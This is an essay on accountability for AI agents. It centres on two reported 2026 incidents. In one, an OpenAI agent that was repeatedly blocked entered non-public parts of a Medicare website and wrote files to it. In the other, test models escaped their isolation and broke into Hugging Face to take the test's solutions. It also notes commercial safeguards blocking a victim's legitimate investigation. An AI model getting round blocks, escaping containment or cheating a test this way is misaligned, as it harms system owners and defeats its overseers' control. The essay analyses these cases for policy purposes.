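The developer of an AI agent with access to the open internet may not know whose systems the agent will reach, whereas a hospital knows which patients its AI has examined and an army knows roughly where it has sent a weapon. The owners of the systems the agent reaches may not notice that it has been there. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of two organisations without permission.

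### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, a research team at OpenAI had an internal model search the internet for information on public spending on medicines. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), the agent was repeatedly blocked, tried other ways to get the information, and entered parts of a government website without permission. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent read both public and non-public files and wrote files to the server. Investigators did not believe that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

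Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next day and confirmed the problem on 15 September, almost three months after the breach.

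OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and promised to set up an Australian task force. The government wanted to bring criminal charges if it could, but had not yet worked out who was legally responsible (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026).

The breach closely resembles the one by the housing charity's agent, but responsibility is easier to assign because OpenAI was developer, deployer and user at once, which left no other firm to blame. Nobody there chose the Medicare portal, but the company did choose to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet. Whether that was careless depends on what it knew in June. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that it had seen "early signs" of agents using the internet in unintended ways before the Hugging Face intrusion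 in July. If some of those signs came before 18 June, OpenAI can be blamed in the ordinary way. The delay in telling Australia is easier to judge, because OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August at the latest and could have reported it at any time after that.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such work, and it ran the test in an environment it considered highly isolated. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models nevertheless reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke into the company's systems to get them.

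Hugging Face detected the intruders and stopped them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that the intruders had reached some internal datasets and several credentials its services use, but that the company had found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside investigators, and it told the police. OpenAI later found that its models had also used four accounts on other services.

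Hugging Face used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out within hours what the intruders had done. It knew they were AI agents, but not whose model they ran on. This left what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic responsibility gap. The gap closed on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the models were its own.

OpenAI answered for the intrusion at Hugging Face within days, but took twelve weeks to answer for the one at Services Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had caught the agents and published what it found, whereas Services Australia had noticed nothing and so could not ask for an explanation.

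It also seems possible to hold someone responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI set its models to attack systems, turned off the protections that would have restrained them, and relied on the isolation of the test environment. It did not foresee that they would attack Hugging Face, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the isolation was good enough by the standards of the time. But anyone who measures how well a system attacks computers has an obvious reason to ask what will happen if it attacks the wrong one. Afterwards OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and tightened its controls, which slowed its research. It also asked the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved.

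### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, want the law to classify AI systems much as medieval English law classified animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine" framework, which classifies systems by how much risk they pose and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for them.

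| | An accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: the owner corrects mistakes and compensates people | Fox: the law mostly tolerates it |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: closer regulation, and the owner is liable | Wolf: medieval communities set out to eliminate it |

New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that answer, but the city offered the chatbot to the public and remains responsible for correcting its mistakes. The bakery's van is more dangerous because it can kill people, but a court can also find the companies behind it.

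OpenAI's agents are harder to classify. They had an owner when they broke into Hugging Face, and it came forward, so they were more like a pit bull that had got out of the yard than the wolf, which is how Farrar presents the intrusion. The framework's question about accountability combines whether a system has an owner, whether a victim can identify the owner, and whether the owner can still control the system. In mid-July, the agents had an owner, but Hugging Face could not identify it, and the owner had lost control of them.

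Under English law, the keeper of an animal that escapes remains responsible for it. The Animals Act 1971 treats them as its keeper until someone else takes it on. If lawmakers adopted the same rule for AI agents, someone would be responsible for nearly all the agents that investigators could trace to a developer. The rule would be less useful against an agent that someone builds from a freely downloadable model and runs under a false name, because the victim may never learn who its owner is.

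### Ruling out full autonomy

More than a year before the intrusion, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that nobody should build the most autonomous kind of agent. They rank systems by how much control people hand over to them. At the bottom, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and, higher still, whether to go on to another step. At the top, it writes and runs new code without limits set in advance.

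"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that the risk to people grows with each increase in autonomy, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset that risk. It gives an example from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that some 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by checking the warning against other systems.

The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. It is less relevant to an agent that collects rents, where the worst mistake is far smaller and the benefit of working unattended may be large. Risk rises with autonomy, but the benefits may rise too, so the added risk alone does not settle where to stop. The answer also depends on what "limits" means. An agent that writes and runs code inside a sealed workspace would still be permissible, and agents now do much of their useful work this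 way.

A developer that follows this advice gives up using agents for work that nobody has time to supervise. In return, someone always has some control over what the agent does and can therefore be blameworthy for a harm. But a charity worker who clicks "approve" 5,000 times in an evening is only in a "moral crumple zone", where a person takes the blame for harm they had little control over.

The July test also raises a problem that Mitchell and colleagues' proposal does not solve. OpenAI had limited its models' autonomy, but the models got past the limits. Deciding against full autonomy therefore helps only to the extent that the developer can contain the models.

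### Autonomy for what people can undo

A less drastic policy lets the agent act alone only where its mistakes would be small or reversible. Suppose the charity's agent takes 5,000 steps on a Friday evening. In 4,990 of them, it reads open web pages or rearranges its own notes. In the other 10, it logs in to something, sends something or publishes something. If the researcher has to approve only those 10, at two minutes each, she will finish in 20 minutes. Approving all 5,000 at the same pace would take her 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

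She would then have a real chance to ask why a folder of public data contained 40,000 names. If she published it without looking, she would deserve some of the blame. There might be nobody to blame for the other 4,990 steps, but that would matter little if the steps were sorted correctly.

Sorting tasks by their stakes is the hard part. Looking up figures on medicine spending is a very low-stakes task, yet OpenAI's agent ended up inside a government server while doing it. The stakes rose partway through, when the agent stopped reading what the site offered and looked for another way in. A developer therefore has to limit actions instead of tasks, and something other than the agent has to enforce those limits. The label "reversible" can also mislead. The owner of a deleted database may be able to restore it from a copy within hours, but if an agent publishes a tenant's address and her former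 husband sees it, nobody can undo that, even though no data was lost.

This policy makes agents much less convenient. An agent that needs approval on a Friday night may do nothing until Monday, and some customers will choose one that doesn't wait. When an agent causes harm because the developer wrongly classed a dangerous action as safe, the developer is the obvious party to hold responsible.

### Widening autonomy in stages

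Developers can also extend an agent's autonomy as evidence accumulates, as Utah does with AI that prescribes medication. An agent might start on copies of websites, then move to real sites whose owners have agreed to take part, and only then work on the open internet. The main benefit is that the manager who approves each stage knows how the agent did in the last one. She can explain to a victim why she thought the agent was ready, and if she approved it despite bad results, she is blameworthy.

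Small early stages find common faults and miss rare ones. If an agent oversteps once in a million tasks, the chance that a stage of 10,000 tasks will reveal it is only

1 − 0.999999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%.

The developer would need about three million tasks without an incident to be 95% confident that the incident rate is no higher than one in a million. An agent that does ten million tasks a week would complete that many in about two days, but the public would already be exposed to any harm it does. The developer also has to start again with each new model, which is a serious disadvantage if every stage takes a month and a rival releases a model every few weeks.

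One of OpenAI's incidents happened during research and the other during a test, and neither involved a customer. A staged scheme that began at release would have missed both. An agent that can reach a website can harm the site's owner even if nobody is selling the agent yet, so the first stage has to begin inside the laboratory.

### An owner, a log, a switch and a policy

The remaining approach is to leave the agent's autonomy unchanged and prepare for accidents. The developer names someone who will answer for the agent, logs what it does, makes sure a person can stop it, and takes out insurance.

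If the agents in Hugging Face's systems had been labeled with their owner's name, the company would not have had to wonder whose they were. But an agent that has slipped past its limits can't be relied on to label itself, so it is safer for the developer's network to attach the label to everything the agent sends out. The victim also needs a contact point. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread for a day and a half in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

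Logs let the developer explain what an agent did, but only if someone reads them. OpenAI established in August what its agent had done in June, so the record existed, but it was one run among billions. Logs are also expensive to store and may reveal a lot about what customers have asked their agents to do. A way to stop the agent likewise helps only if someone notices that it needs stopping. No one at OpenAI or Services Australia seems to have noticed the Medicare breach while it was happening.

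This approach secures answerability, and the insurance makes it more likely that there will be money to cover any liability. The approach does not make anyone blameworthy, and it does the least of all the approaches to prevent the harm. Those limits are acceptable for mistakes that money and an explanation can largely repair.

For the charity's agent, it is probably sensible to combine this approach with approval for the few actions that nobody can undo. Neither would cost the charity much. But a developer that removes an agent's safeguards to test how well it attacks computers should first have outsiders try to break the isolation, and someone should watch the agent throughout the test.

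### If one firm holds back

A developer that chooses the more cautious options may lose customers to one that does not. Suppose that two firms' agents each do ten million tasks a week. The first firm's agent oversteps twice per million tasks and the second's three times, so together they overstep 50 times a week. The first firm then adds approval steps, which cut its rate to one per million but annoy its customers. If six million of its weekly tasks move to the rival, the total becomes

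4 × 1 + 16 × 3 = 52.

The cautious firm has halved its rate of harm but lost more than half of its business, and total harm has risen slightly. If only two million tasks had moved to the other firm, the total would have fallen to 44. If both firms had to add the approval steps, it would fall to 20.

Hugging Face's investigation is a small example of a customer switching models. Its staff first tried to analyse the intruders' activity with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The providers' caution prevented nothing in this case, because Hugging Face, the victim of the crime, switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run.

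Developers have an interest in exaggerating this argument, since it makes every precaution look pointless. It applies only where customers can easily switch and the rival is more dangerous. Many organisations would pay extra for an agent that won't break into a government server in their name. Even where the argument is sound, it concerns total harm, so if the first firm drops its precautions and its agent exposes the tenant's address, the firm cannot justify this to her by saying that a rival's agent would have done the same.

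The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that because the market rewards speed, regulation should create "equally strong incentives for safety". The Australian prime minister's department led the review after the Medicare breach.

### Rules for every developer

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined a set of common rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under these rules, the most advanced developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. A developer that built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

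Evaluators inside the laboratory would have been well placed to question both of OpenAI's experiments. A waiting period that binds every American developer puts each of them at less of a competitive disadvantage than one it adopts alone, because its American rivals have to wait too. Foreign developers would not have to wait unless their governments agreed to something similar.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules have come to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, Axios reported in December 2026. The charge has some merit. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million, so established firms may welcome rules that ruin their smaller competitors. New York avoids most of this problem by applying the main duties of its new law only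 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which the same cost would be at most 4%. But this exempts small firms from those duties, even though their agents can break into a database just as well. The charge is a reason to look closely at who pays for a rule, but it does not show that evaluators would find nothing.

Microsoft has tried writing rules for itself. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed the code would have returned from the Medicare portal with nothing, which is what OpenAI's researchers should have wanted. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and writing down how a model should behave does not ensure that it will.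 Microsoft can also change the code whenever it likes. The code still helps to assign responsibility, because a firm that publishes such a standard and then ignores it can hardly claim that it didn't know what care required.

American states have so far focused on making developers disclose more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law and, from 2028, will also become the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

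California's law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. It counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and its other categories concern catastrophic risks, stolen models and models that deceive their developers. The reports also go to a state office, which would not have helped Services Australia unless someone at that office had passed the news on. A deadline like California's, counted from 12 August, would have required OpenAI to report the breach by 27 August, and one like New York's by 15 August. OpenAI reported it on 10 September. In the statement that Engadget quotes, OpenAI says there is no clear standard yet for reporting misbehaviour by models during training and testing.

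Australia plans to fill this gap by creating an AI safety regulator and making AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also mentions "significant penalties". The legislation is due in 2027.

Reporting and audits help people trace a harm to the developer and find out what it knew, which makes carelessness easier to prove. They do not determine who owes the victim an explanation or compensation. For compensation, the victim still depends on liability law. California's AB 316 has removed one legal defense, and strict liability would make even careful firms pay. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially the liability of model developers.

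Australia is considering an offence that would go further than disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which include looking at options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. If someone acting for a company bribes a foreign official for the company's benefit, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. But the offence depends on another person's crime, and an AI agent cannot commit one. For the same reason, a commander escapes liability for what an autonomous weapon does. Parliament would have to make the company guilty when its agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer with adequate procedures would still have a defence, so the offence would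 punish carelessness, but no one would be responsible for harm that happened without it.
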